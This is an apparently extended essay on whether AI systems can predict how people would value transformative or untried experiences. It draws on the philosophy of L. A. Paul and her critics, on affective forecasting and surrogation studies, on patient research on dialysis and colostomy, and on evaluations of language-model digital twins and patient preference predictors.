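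Cath also gives a reason to think that judging an experience doesn't require having had it. Paul accepts that someone who has often holidayed on the Isle of Skye can decide whether to go again by imagining another trip. But imagination is an imperfect copy of experience. Even picturing a friend's face leaves out much of what one would see in person, and picturing a whole holiday leaves out far more. If an imperfect model based on memory is good enough, one based on similar experiences and other people's descriptions could be good enough too. Replying that the holidaymaker doesn't need to imagine anything, because she remembers enjoying Skye, would weaken Paul's position, since other people can supply this kind of information about places she has never been.

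This shows that a rough estimate is possible, but any particular estimate may still be poor. A childless person's model of parenthood may leave out the feeling that would matter most to them, perhaps the love a parent feels on first holding a newborn. Cath answers that most people have loved and worried about someone, and that the parent of an eight-year-old also has only an imperfect model of what the first weeks were like. This answer is reasonable for parenthood but would not work for a new sense. Cath concedes that a blind saxophonist offered surgery to restore his sight has no experience similar enough to build on.

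Cath therefore suggests that whether an experience is transformative depends on how well a particular person can model it now. The same war might be more transformative for a librarian than for the ambulance officer. A person could also get better at modelling an experience before deciding, by reading, talking to people or trying something similar.

### Estimating the value without the feeling

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa object to the second premise more directly in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). They point out that how an experience feels is different from how much someone values it, since one person may prefer the taste of sugar and another the taste of salt. A person can therefore know how much they would value an experience without knowing how it would feel. Few people have spent a year in solitary confinement, but most can be confident they would hate it.

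The best example is the Mystery Closet, a fairground attraction that gives customers an experience almost none of them have had before. Thousands have gone in, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Someone outside has an excellent reason to go in, despite having no idea what the experience is like. Besides testimony, people can use what they observe in others and their own similar experiences as evidence. A lifelong teetotaller can see that a laughing drunk is enjoying herself, and someone who has been revolted by every intensely salty food they have tried can expect to dislike Vegemite.

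According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul's discussion of Mary conflates two kinds of ignorance. Before she leaves the room, Mary does not know what red looks like or whether seeing it will frighten or delight her. The second is ordinary uncertainty about what will happen, which decision theory is designed to handle. An AI could remove that uncertainty by correctly predicting that Mary will be delighted, but she would still not know what red looks like.

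One objection to Paul's argument is that, if it worked, it would apply to far more than major life choices. Someone who accepts a first date has some chance of eventually becoming a parent, so they too would have to put a value on parenthood. Almost any decision could lead to some new experience, so the argument would imply that almost no decision can be rational, which is hard to believe.

Paul's intensity problem is harder to answer, because calling a fruit "delicious" does not convey how delicious it is. But someone choosing between two fruits only needs to know which they would prefer, and people who have eaten both can say which they preferred. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul accepts relying on testimony in cases like the Mystery Closet. She thinks testimony becomes a problem when people's verdicts vary widely, as they do about many major experiences. This objection is much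 weaker, because it concerns the quality of the evidence.

According to Daoust's *Transformative Experiences, Rational Decisions and Shark Attacks*, Paul makes a similar concession in her book. A person could perhaps choose rationally whether to have a child if they had fine-grained information about how they in particular would respond. Paul doubts that research will provide such information in the near future. An AI that extrapolates preferences is an attempt to provide it, so on Paul's account its usefulness depends largely on how accurate its predictions are.

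*How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) offers another reason for optimism: other facts about an experience, together with what the person is like, determine how it feels, and one can know these facts in advance. But the facts only help someone who also knows which feelings go with them. Frank Jackson's Mary knew all the physical facts about seeing red but could not work out how it feels. A predictor therefore needs evidence connecting the facts to people's reactions.

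### Refusing to swim with sharks

People reasonably refuse some experiences they have never had. They don't need to have been attacked by a shark to decide against swimming with hungry ones, even though an attack would be new to them and might change their core preferences. Paul agrees that this refusal is rational. As Daoust explains, Paul thinks people can know that a shark attack would be bad without mentally simulating it.

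This makes it less clear why anyone needs a simulation in other cases. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, points out that a person might, for all they know, find being mauled ecstatic. We do not take that possibility seriously, so it is unclear why a prospective parent should abandon a well-supported expectation just because they might turn out to be unusual.

Campbell and Mosquera (2020), whose argument Daoust sets out, argue that shark attacks are hard to treat as a special exception. They consider a series of unfamiliar lives, each with one more second of intense pain per day than the last. The lives at the far end are so painful that anyone can reject them without having lived them. If nobody can evaluate the milder ones this way, then at some point in the series a single extra second of pain per day must make a life possible to evaluate, which seems implausible.

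Daoust's solution is that people can partly imagine a shark attack, because they know what pain is like and what it is like to adapt to a harder life. They may not know what they will care about afterwards. They might take up first aid or campaign for shark nets, but the attack itself would not satisfy any preferences they are likely to have. Having a child is different because it could satisfy some possible later preferences, such as wanting a family's love, and frustrate others, such as wanting sleep and no responsibilities.

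A rough idea of an experience's value can be enough to decide whether to have it. Suppose staying on the beach is worth 0 and a shark attack is worth somewhere between -1,000 and -100. Although this range is wide, every value in it is below 0, so the person can refuse. Now suppose pineapple is worth 6 and durian is worth somewhere between -5 and 10. This range is much narrower, but it includes values on both sides of 6, so the person needs to know more. The shark case shows that Paul's second and fourth premises cannot both be true as they stand. The second is false if the rough range counts as an approximate value, and the fourth is false if it does not.

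### Predicting a verdict

A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can use medical knowledge and other patients' cases to predict that one will hurt badly and that the patient will want pain relief. Similarly, an AI that has never tasted anything could predict that someone will like durian.

Two of Paul's footnotes help show how much room her argument leaves for judging an experience one has not had. In one, she says that even if a perfect duplicate of you had a child and told you about it, you probably still wouldn't know what it was like. An AI simulating a person having a new experience would be trying to create such a duplicate. The simulation could show whether the duplicate liked durian, even if it could not convey the taste, and that would be excellent evidence of whether the actual person would like it. In the other, Paul accepts that Mary, with a complete science, might know which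 beliefs and desires seeing red would cause, but she sets this possibility aside because ordinary people lack such knowledge.

Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, argues that people can usually judge an experience without knowing what it feels like. If an experience is valuable to someone because they like how it feels, they only need to know that they will like it to know its value. Bykvist imagines a crystal ball that tells a person exactly how happy and wealthy they would be as a parent, how their career would go and how happy the child would be. Bykvist uses the term "texture fetishist" for someone who still could not assess parenthood without knowing exactly how it feels. Bykvist thinks such people are rare and that rationality doesn't require anyone to become one.

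This is convincing for many choices, but the crystal ball provides much more than a verdict. Suppose an AI predicts only that a man would value durian at 9. He doesn't know whether he would like the flavour or just the novelty, which matters if he is thinking of buying a crate. The AI could also predict how much he would value his second durian and his hundredth. But it would have to predict why he would want more as well, because he might enjoy the taste or the fruit might have caused a craving.

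Some people's reasons for trying something have little to do with whether they will like it. Paul proposes that people facing a transformative choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Bykvist thinks this is a sensible reason to try durian but would usually sound frivolous as a reason to have a child or join a war. Someone who collects unusual tastes might want to try durian even if an AI correctly predicted that they would hate it. The AI would give them the wrong advice if it reported only how much they would enjoy it.

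The reason is even harder to give for parenthood. A mother who is glad she had her daughter will probably explain why by talking about her daughter, not about how glad she is. An AI can tell a childless woman that she would be glad too, but the child who would be her reason does not exist yet, so she can accept the prediction without being able to feel the attachment it describes.

Besides reporting the verdict, an AI could compare the new experience to the closest ones the person has had. For instance, it could tell someone who likes custard that ripe durian has a similar texture. This would bring them closer to what Cath calls silver knowledge and let them check whether the verdict makes sense to them. Such comparisons would be much less help to the blind saxophonist, who might have to rely on the verdict alone.

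### Holding a preference on trust

Friedman calls a preference informed if it is based on information about the options, including what they are like and what happens in them. Suppose an ice cream company introduces two flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander. Someone who knows only the names cannot have an informed preference between them, but could form one after learning that one is mint chocolate chip and the other is Oreo. If an AI instead correctly told them that they would prefer Abracadabra, they would learn something important about the two options but still not know what is in either.

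Whether the person's new preference is informed depends on what they want. If they want whichever flavour they would enjoy most, the AI has given them the relevant fact. If an informed preference means wanting the ice cream for its minty taste, they do not have one yet, but they have good evidence that they would have one after tasting it. Until then, they are deferring to a reliable source, which can be sensible. Bykvist notes that people buying wine they can't taste first rely on experts who know what they tend to enjoy.

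A preference held on trust still depends on its source. If the AI withdraws its prediction, the person loses their reason to choose Abracadabra ice cream, whereas someone who has tasted it and liked it can go on wanting it. The AI also should not treat the person's new preference as confirmation of its prediction, since the prediction produced the preference. The person's reaction to tasting the ice cream would test the prediction, but for a decision like having a child, such a test comes too late to help them choose.

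Paul thinks that relying on outside evidence can make a choice less one's own. Her example is Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of evidence that she would be better off childless. Paul finds this bizarre. Friedman replies that decision theory is about how to act on one's preferences and does not require forming them by imagining the outcomes. If Sally acts on something she cares about deeply, it is hard to see why the choice isn't hers. Dougherty and colleagues similarly distinguish between imagining an experience from one's own point of view and trying to satisfy one's own desires. Authenticity may require the second, but Sally can use other people's evidence to do it.

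Bykvist agrees, provided Sally wanted a child because she expected to be happy. It would be different if she had no view of her own and stayed childless because a social scientist told her to, since she would be giving someone else control over her future. An AI can respect this difference by telling Sally its prediction about her happiness and letting her decide how much that matters. She may discover that she wants a child even if having one would make her less happy.

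## Predicting a reaction from people who have had the experience

Sally's belief that a child would make her happy is a prediction about her own feelings, and psychologists have compared many such predictions with what people later felt. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) divide these predictions into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong they will be and how long they will last. People usually get the first part right, especially if they have had similar experiences. Their most common mistake is to overestimate an event's lasting effect on their feelings, which Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias.

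In one of the central studies, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998, *Immune Neglect*) asked students at the University of Texas to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a romantic break-up rated themselves at 5.27 and predicted 3.89 for two months after one. The 36 students whose break-up was no more than two months old rated themselves at 5.42. The gap between forecast and reported happiness is large, about one standard deviation. Forecasts of good news were much more accurate. Single students predicted 5.79 for six months into a relationship, and students in relationships reported between 5.71 and 5.91.

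This design compares some people's predictions with other people's reports, and some of the students with a recent break-up may have wanted it. The researchers therefore studied professors denied tenure, a permanent university post, since hardly anyone wants to be refused it. Assistant professors predicted an average happiness of 3.42 over the first five years after a refusal, while those who had been refused reported 4.71, though the second figure comes from only seven people. The predictions for the following five years were about right.

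Wilson and Gilbert describe a simulated dating game in which the experimenters decided at random who won, which avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of people. People who only imagined losing expected to feel worse than the actual losers did. In one version, those who imagined losing also asked for a larger dose of a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug than the actual losers did, so the error affected their choices as well as their forecasts.

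People mispredict their reactions partly because they imagine the event and leave out the rest of their lives. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who predict their mood after a big win without thinking of the deadlines and car repairs that will also be on their minds. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) explains that someone asked about life as a blind person tends to imagine *becoming* blind rather than being blind. An AI that copied how a person imagines blindness would copy this mistake, so it needs to predict what an ordinary day would be like two years after the person became blind.

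### Asking a stranger

The alternative is surrogation, predicting one's own reaction to an experience from the reports of others who have had it. Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson published two experiments on it in *Science* in 2009. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), 33 women in the first experiment each went on a five-minute speed date with a male student. Before the date, each woman saw either the man's photograph and profile or only another woman's rating of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. She then predicted on a scale from 1 to 100 how much she would enjoy the date, and afterward rated how much she had enjoyed it.

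Women who saw a stranger's rating made forecasting errors that were, on average, 49 per cent smaller than those of women who saw the man's profile. Even so, 84 per cent of the women thought that a profile would better help them predict their reaction to a date with a different man. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) reproduces the abstract, which gives the sample as 25, probably because the first women to meet the men had no earlier rating to see.

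In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a fellow student read a story they had written and assigned them an unflattering personality type. Some read descriptions of the personality types. Others saw only how another student had felt after being assigned the same type, and their predictions had 63 per cent less error.

Both experiments involved minor events and students who had a lot in common. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) applies the result to an eight-day cruise, recommending the opinion of any stranger who has just got off the boat. Whether this is good advice depends on how much passengers differ. In a passage that Bownds quotes, the researchers say that surrogation is by definition better than imagination when people react alike and imagine badly, and worse when they react differently and imagine well. They did not claim to know which case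 is more typical of everyday life.

A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose people's reactions vary around their average with standard deviation σ, and the person deciding is like a random member of the group that is reporting. If an AI uses the average of n reports as its prediction, the expected squared error is

σ²(1 + 1/n)

If people's reactions to an experience have a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points, a prediction based on one stranger's report is typically off by about 14 points, and one based on the average of 100 reports is off by about 10. Someone whose own imagination is typically off by 12 points should therefore trust it over one stranger's report, but the average of 100 reports is more accurate than either. An AI could average a million reports, but its typical error would not fall below σ. To do better, it has to find people who resemble the person deciding, so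 that their reactions vary less.

In a later grant report, posted on Grantome, the Harvard investigators write that friends' reports were no more useful than strangers', although people believed they were more useful. This is surprising, since people tend to befriend those who share their tastes. An AI looking for good surrogates would have to find out from the data which similarities matter.

### Dialysis patients and healthy people's guesses

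Illness provides a harder test, because it can change a person's whole life and most people would refuse it. Dialysis patients, whose kidneys have failed, usually spend about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filters their blood. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 of these patients with 49 healthy people of the same race and sex and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments during the day. At each beep, they rated the mood they had been in just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, the healthy people guessed what their mood would be if they had been on dialysis for a year or more, and the patients guessed what theirs would be if they had never been ill.

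| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Guess for a described life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Guess for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The recorded moods did not differ significantly, although the study was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 0.23. The healthy people's guess was more than one point (1.7 standard deviations) below the patients' recorded mood, because they expected to feel bad on average when the patients felt good.

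These figures allow a rough check of surrogation. The standard error of the patients' average implies that individual patients' moods had a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the healthy people would have reacted as the patients did, one randomly chosen patient's mood would have predicted a healthy person's with a typical error of about 0.7, whereas the healthy people's own guesses were off by at least 1.08.

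The patients' figures may be misleading. Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who refused but filled in a short questionnaire reported about the same mood, 0.74. Patients might also have lower standards for a "very pleasant" moment. Riis and colleagues doubt this, because the gap between patients and healthy people persists in other studies that use more clearly defined scales. No survey of this kind can include patients who found dialysis so unbearable that they stopped it and died.

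The patients were also mistaken. They thought they would be at 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy people were only at 0.83. The patients were reliable about life on dialysis but not about life without it, even though they had once lived without it. An AI should therefore be wary of asking people to compare their present life with their earlier one. It can instead ask each group about its present life and make the comparison itself.

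An AI cannot assume that an experience will turn out better than people fear. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that patients in pain valued life with pain less than other people did. The researchers had expected outsiders to underestimate how bad a condition is when it has no clear outward sign. For conditions that people do get used to, an AI might improve the person's own forecast instead of replacing it. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe exercises that reduced the error in such forecasts by drawing people's attention to how they would adapt.

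Even a perfect forecast of someone's mood would not be enough to determine what they prefer. Riis and colleagues note that people also care about meaning, achievement and identity, and may fear illness because of its effects on these things.

### Patients who disagree about the same condition

A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Some are permanent, but surgeons later reverse others to restore normal bowel function. In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 members of the public online and 195 patients by post, including 100 whose colostomies had been reversed.

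They measured preferences with a time trade-off, in which people say how much life they would give up to be free of a condition. Someone who thinks ten years with a colostomy is as good as eight healthy years values life with a colostomy at 0.8, a loss of 0.2. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about the same as members of the public. In the lecture *QALYs versus Experience*, Kahneman (2008) put the former patients' loss at twice the current patients'. If current patients would give up one year in ten, for instance, former patients would give up two. Yet he reported little or no difference in mood between the three groups.

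Both groups of patients had lived with and without a colostomy, so both seem to pass Mill's test of acquaintance with the two options. Yet they disagreed, and their views depended on whether they currently had a colostomy. This is a problem for any account on which acquaintance with the options settles what a person would prefer. Current patients resemble the later self, who is living with the effects of the experience, while former patients are closer to the informed self, who knows about the experience from outside it. An AI can't determine which group to ask by collecting more reports.

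Whether either group is mistaken depends on why they disagree. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered. They may have applied a theory of how bad their days with a colostomy must have been instead of recalling them. Memory can mislead people about how bad an experience was. Kahneman describes two men who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. One suffered for 8 minutes. The other suffered for 22 and spent more time at every level of pain, but the first man remembered his colonoscopy as substantially worse because it ended at a very painful moment. If the former colostomy patients also misremembered how bad their experience was, an AI should rely on current patients.

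Kahneman's own explanation is that people value changes from where they are now, not final states. He compares a sure £2 million with an equal chance of £1 million or £3 million. Someone who now has £1 million will usually take the sure sum, while someone who has £3 million is much more likely to gamble, because to them £2 million is a loss. In the same way, a former patient judges a colostomy as the loss of a healthy body, while a current patient judges it as ordinary life. *It must be awful for them* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2006) similarly suggests that patients and others may differ in perspective without either group simply overvaluing or undervaluing the condition. On this view, the AI should report both judgments, because neither is an error to correct.

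A third possibility is that the former patients remembered accurately and really did have a worse time. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months, starting a week after the operation. They expected patients with irreversible colostomies to become happier than those who might have theirs reversed, and found that people adapted to a permanent disability but not to a temporary one. People who are waiting for a condition to end may never get used to it. If so, former patients are the right people to ask for someone facing a temporary colostomy, but not for someone facing a permanent one.

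### People who chose the experience

Most people who eat durian have chosen to, unlike people who have kidney failure. Suppose 20 out of 100 people choose to try durian and rate it 8 on average, while the other 80 would rate it 4 if they tried it. All 100 rate pineapple 6. An AI that reads only the durian reviews will recommend durian over pineapple to everybody, which is bad advice for most of the people who chose not to try it. Reading more reviews will make the AI more confident but no more accurate, because people who haven't tried durian don't review it.

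The AI is usually trying to extrapolate the preference of someone who has refused the experience. For durian, the most useful reports come from people who also didn't want it but ate it anyway, perhaps because a host served it. People who became parents despite not wanting to are harder to find, and the few there are may differ from other reluctant people in other ways. Selection may also affect the colostomy survey, if the patients who hated their colostomies most were the most eager to have them reversed.

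### Averages that describe nobody

Paul worries about testimony when people's verdicts vary widely, and an average can hide that variation. Suppose 60 people in 100 would rate durian at 9 and the other 40 would rate it at 1. The average is 5.8, just below pineapple at 6, so an AI that knows only the average will recommend pineapple to everyone, including the 60 people who would have liked durian better by 3 points.

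If the AI cannot tell the two groups apart, it should still recommend pineapple. Durian is the better choice only for someone with more than a 62.5 per cent chance of liking it, and the average person's chance is 60 per cent. But a little information about the person could change the advice. If a test classified people in each group correctly 80 per cent of the time, someone it classified as a durian lover would have an 86 per cent chance of being one, and the expected value of durian for them would be about 7.9.

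How easily a person feels disgust may predict their well-being after a colostomy. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2007) surveyed 195 patients to test this in *Sensitivity to disgust, stigma, and adjustment to life with a colostomy*. If it does, squeamish patients are a better guide for a squeamish person than the average patient is. A model fitted to one person's past reactions would take this matching further.

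### Reports that defend a choice

People are also motivated to think well of their choices. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "psychological immune system" for the ways people make the best of a bad situation, such as deciding after a broken engagement that the partner was never right for them. People generally do not notice themselves doing this, so they leave it out of their forecasts.

Suppose moving abroad would give each person in a group a life worth 5, and staying would give them a life worth 6. Some move and some stay, and everyone later overrates the life they chose by 2 points. The movers rate their lives at 7 and think staying would have been worth 6. The stayers rate theirs at 8 and think moving would have been worth 5. Both groups will tell an AI that they chose well if it asks them. If the AI instead compares the movers' 7 with the stayers' 8, it will correctly conclude that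 staying is better, because both ratings are too high by the same amount.

The comparison fails if one group adds more to its ratings than the other. Movers who could never come back might add 4, which would raise their rating to 9 and make moving look better than staying. *Happily Hopeless* suggests this could happen, since it found that patients adapted better to a condition they could not escape. Parents cannot undo having a child, whereas many childless people could still have one, so a difference between their reports might partly reflect which group had more need to accept its situation.

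It also matters whether rationalising has made the mover feel better or has only changed what they report. If they are pretending to be happier, their life is still worth 5. But if they really have cheered up, their days are as pleasant as they report, and an AI that predicts how someone will feel after moving should include the improvement. The same person would probably have found reasons to be glad they stayed, so the AI has to add those points to its estimate for staying as well.

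## Predicting a reaction with a model of the individual

Other people's reports show how reactions to an experience vary, but not how a particular person would react. To predict that, an AI has to use what it knows about the person, and the simplest evidence is how they reacted to similar experiences.

Cognitive scientists have formalised this reasoning as a hierarchical Bayesian model, which sorts experiences into nested categories and updates the predictions for each category as evidence comes in. In their example, a man at a street market finds a yellow fruit shaped like a grape. He has liked every grape he has tried, and he knows that shape is a better guide to taste than colour, since green grapes taste like purple ones and nothing like green broccoli. He therefore takes the fruit for a grape, expects to like it and eats it. The model sets no limit on the number of categories, so it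 can also classify something as a new fruit or a new kind of food.

A simplified calculation shows why the level of novelty matters. Suppose a person has tried n things of one kind and liked k of them. If every rate of liking between 0 and 1 seemed equally probable before they tried any (a uniform prior), the chance that they will like the next one is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Someone who liked 7 of the 8 cheeses they have tried has an 8 in 10 chance of liking a ninth. If they are instead offered a kind of food they have never tried, the prediction depends on how often they have liked new kinds of food, not on their record with cheese. If they liked 3 of the 5 kinds they have tried, the chance is 4 in 7, or 0.57. The second prediction is less certain because it is closer to even odds and rests on fewer cases.

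The gap is large enough to change a decision. As with the untried dessert, suppose the person would value the food at 9 if they liked it and 2 if they didn't, and could instead have something they are sure to value at 6. The ninth cheese has an expected value of 0.80 × 9 + 0.20 × 2 = 7.6, so they should try it. The new kind of food has an expected value of exactly 6, so their record gives them no reason to prefer either option.

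Some foods fall between the two levels. Gjetost is a brown Norwegian cheese that tastes of caramel. If an AI thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the person will react to it as they do to other cheeses, and otherwise treats it as a new kind of food, its prediction is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.73. The model can also include a value for novelty itself. Someone who seeks out unusual tastes and gives any new kind of food an extra point would value the unfamiliar food at 7 on average, and should eat it.

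When there is no precedent, k and n are both zero and the formula gives one half, whatever the experience is. The paper on the hierarchical model acknowledges that the model would have little evidence to use if someone were considering trading one of their senses for a new one. It suggests that such a person might look at how earlier changes in their preferences turned out.

A film recommender applies the same idea to far more data. MovieLens, a non-commercial site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota, uses members' ratings to predict how each member would rate films they have not rated. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared the site's predictions and members' own guesses about films they had not seen with the ratings they later entered. The members' guesses were more accurate than the site's predictions.

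This result may differ from that of the speed-dating experiment, in which a stranger's rating was a better guide than a profile, because most adults have seen hundreds of films and know what they like, whereas the women on the speed dates knew little about the man they were about to meet. The site also displays its predictions next to films, so members could take them into account when guessing, and they may have remembered their guesses when they rated the film.

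### Language models that answer as a particular person

A record of ratings covers one kind of thing, whereas a language model can take in a description of someone's whole life and answer questions about anything, so it is an obvious candidate for predicting reactions to something new. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript in its prompt, instructed it to imitate that person, and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

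The model built from a person's interview gave the same survey answers as that person 68.85 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85, the paper's best-known result. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so most of the accuracy did not depend on the interview.

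Later researchers examined more closely how much information about an individual improves a model's predictions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, meant for building "digital twins", which are language models that answer as particular people. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a news article or apply for a particular job, and each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

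Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the answer scale, then subtracting the result from 1. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation |
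|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A language model with over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

People spent well over two hours giving the 500 answers, but twins based on those answers were not statistically significantly more accurate than twins based on 14 demographic facts. The answers did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still low. Correlations were even lower for questions that asked for a positive or negative evaluation, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict whether a person will like something.

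High accuracy on this measure is easy to achieve. Suppose half of a group would rate durian 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other half would rate it 6. Predicting 5 for everyone is 0.90 accurate, but it doesn't tell anyone which half they are in.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used this kind of prediction as their baseline. They split each answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from the average

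The baseline predicts that each person will give the average of the other participants' answers, which is the simplest form of surrogation. Across four public datasets, it beat the language models by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the variation in people's deviations from the average.

Even a good model would predict deviations poorly if they were mostly noise. To test whether they were, Ahn and colleagues looked at questions that 2,057 people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They estimated that 61 per cent of the variation in deviations was stable over that time. Most of this stable variation was specific to the person and the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. Little of it came from people who give high or low answers to everything. The language model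 recovered about a tenth of the person-and-question part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

An AI advising someone about durian has to know whether that person will like it more than most people do. If the person has never tried durian, the AI can't use the best predictor in the study, which was the person's own earlier answer to the same question.

The models could have made better use of the records. In the Twin-2K-500 data, a standard statistical method called ridge regression explained 15.35 per cent of the variation in deviations using the same records, while the language model explained 5.28 per cent. But the regression had the advantage of being trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. To do the same for durian, a researcher would need a group of people who had filled in the questionnaire and then eaten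 durian.

Ahn and colleagues also report that fine-tuning two models (training them further on people's answers) made them worse at predicting the specific part. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help either. Newer models may do better, but a high overall accuracy score would not be enough to show that they do.

Twins might still be useful for experiences that few people have described. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as close to the true average as the average of a sample of ten people would have been. If fewer than ten people have had an experience, a language model may guess the typical reaction better than an AI could by asking them. But that guess would have to draw on the model's training, which might contain nothing relevant to a really new experience.

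The twins also answered as if they knew more than their human counterparts, and tended to show perfect knowledge in studies with objectively correct answers. This can make a twin a poor model of the informed self. For example, if a twin has an economist's understanding of prices, its answer about moving abroad may change for reasons unrelated to what living abroad is like.

A model may also have read about the experiment used to test it. Peng and colleagues tested for the default effect, people's tendency to keep an option that was already selected for them. The twins showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. A twin that confidently predicts how someone would feel about parenthood may similarly be repeating what parents usually write.

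### Testing predictions about untried experiences

None of these twin studies had people try a new kind of experience and then compared their reactions with the twins' predictions, though some used new material. Peng and colleagues showed people things they had not seen before, and *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) had twins predict how a participant would rate a new health message from the participant's ratings of up to seven others. Reading another health message is still a familiar kind of experience. In the MovieLens study, members made their guesses before they saw the film and rated it afterwards, as such a test requires, but film is also a familiar kind of experience and the predictor was not a language model.

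The missing test would be fairly easy to run with food:

1. Recruit people who have never eaten durian or several other unfamiliar foods. Collect the information the AI will use, including their ratings of foods they know.
2. Ask them how they think they would rate each new food and how sure they are. Have the AI make its own predictions, and keep these secret so that they cannot influence anyone's reaction.
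3. Choose at random which foods each person will eat, and pay enough that people who don't want to eat them still take part.
4. Ask for a rating straight after the meal and another after a second helping a month later. Then let each person choose between the new food and one they already like.
5. Compare the AI's predictions with the ratings and the choices.

*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) already contains the second step's data for films, namely the rating a member expects to give and how certain they are. It also records when a member ignored the question, so researchers can check whether people who make predictions differ from those who don't.

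The AI would have to beat the average rating from other tasters, each person's own guess and a model with only demographic facts to show that it had learned something about individuals. The scoring should subtract each food's average first, as Ahn and colleagues do, so that the AI gets no credit for knowing that most people like mangoes. The second rating matters because nobody can predict the part of a reaction that changes from one month to the next. Some foods should be new recipes with no reviews, so that the AI cannot have read about them. Others should range from a new cheese to something unlike any food the person knows, because the hierarchical model implies that predictions get less accurate as the foods get stranger. If the AI's accuracy fell but its confidence did not, people would have good reason not to trust it about anything important.

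Researchers cannot assign major experiences such as parenthood at random, so they would have to study people who have them anyway. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses data from the LISS panel, a Dutch survey of the same people year after year. It builds a model of each person from answers they gave before 2023, then predicts their later answers. A researcher could apply this method to people who had their first child between the two periods. Most of them would have wanted a child, however, so the researcher would learn little about people who refuse to have one.

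### Patients who can no longer choose

Hospitals already need to predict which treatment a patient would choose when the patient cannot decide because they are unconscious or have severe dementia. In many countries, a relative then has to make a substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able, and the moral claim that this decision is the right one to follow. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions that exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

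Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found them wrong in about a third of cases. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* says that many also find the task extremely stressful. It adds that often no option is medically superior, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

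In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values, experiences and treatment preferences, and use the results to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. This resembles the demographic version of a digital twin. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version closer to the full twin, a language model trained further on what the individual patient has written and done.

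Marchegiani (2026) argues against the personalised predictor in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's emails and posts contain good evidence of what they would want, the family and doctors can read it themselves, with more of its context than the model would preserve. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that reflects, at best, what similar people want.

Much of the evidence about a patient probably falls between these cases. Suppose a man never wrote about feeding tubes but complained for months about depending on his daughter after he broke a hip. His complaints are relevant to whether he would want years of nursing care, but they don't settle it, and his family may never find them among 40,000 messages. A model could combine many such weak clues. The ridge regression suggests that people's records contain useful clues, but the evidence from digital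 twins suggests that language models are poor at using them. A personalised predictor would mostly give the family an average prediction presented as the patient's own. At present it would be safer for the model to find the messages about the hip and show them to the daughter.

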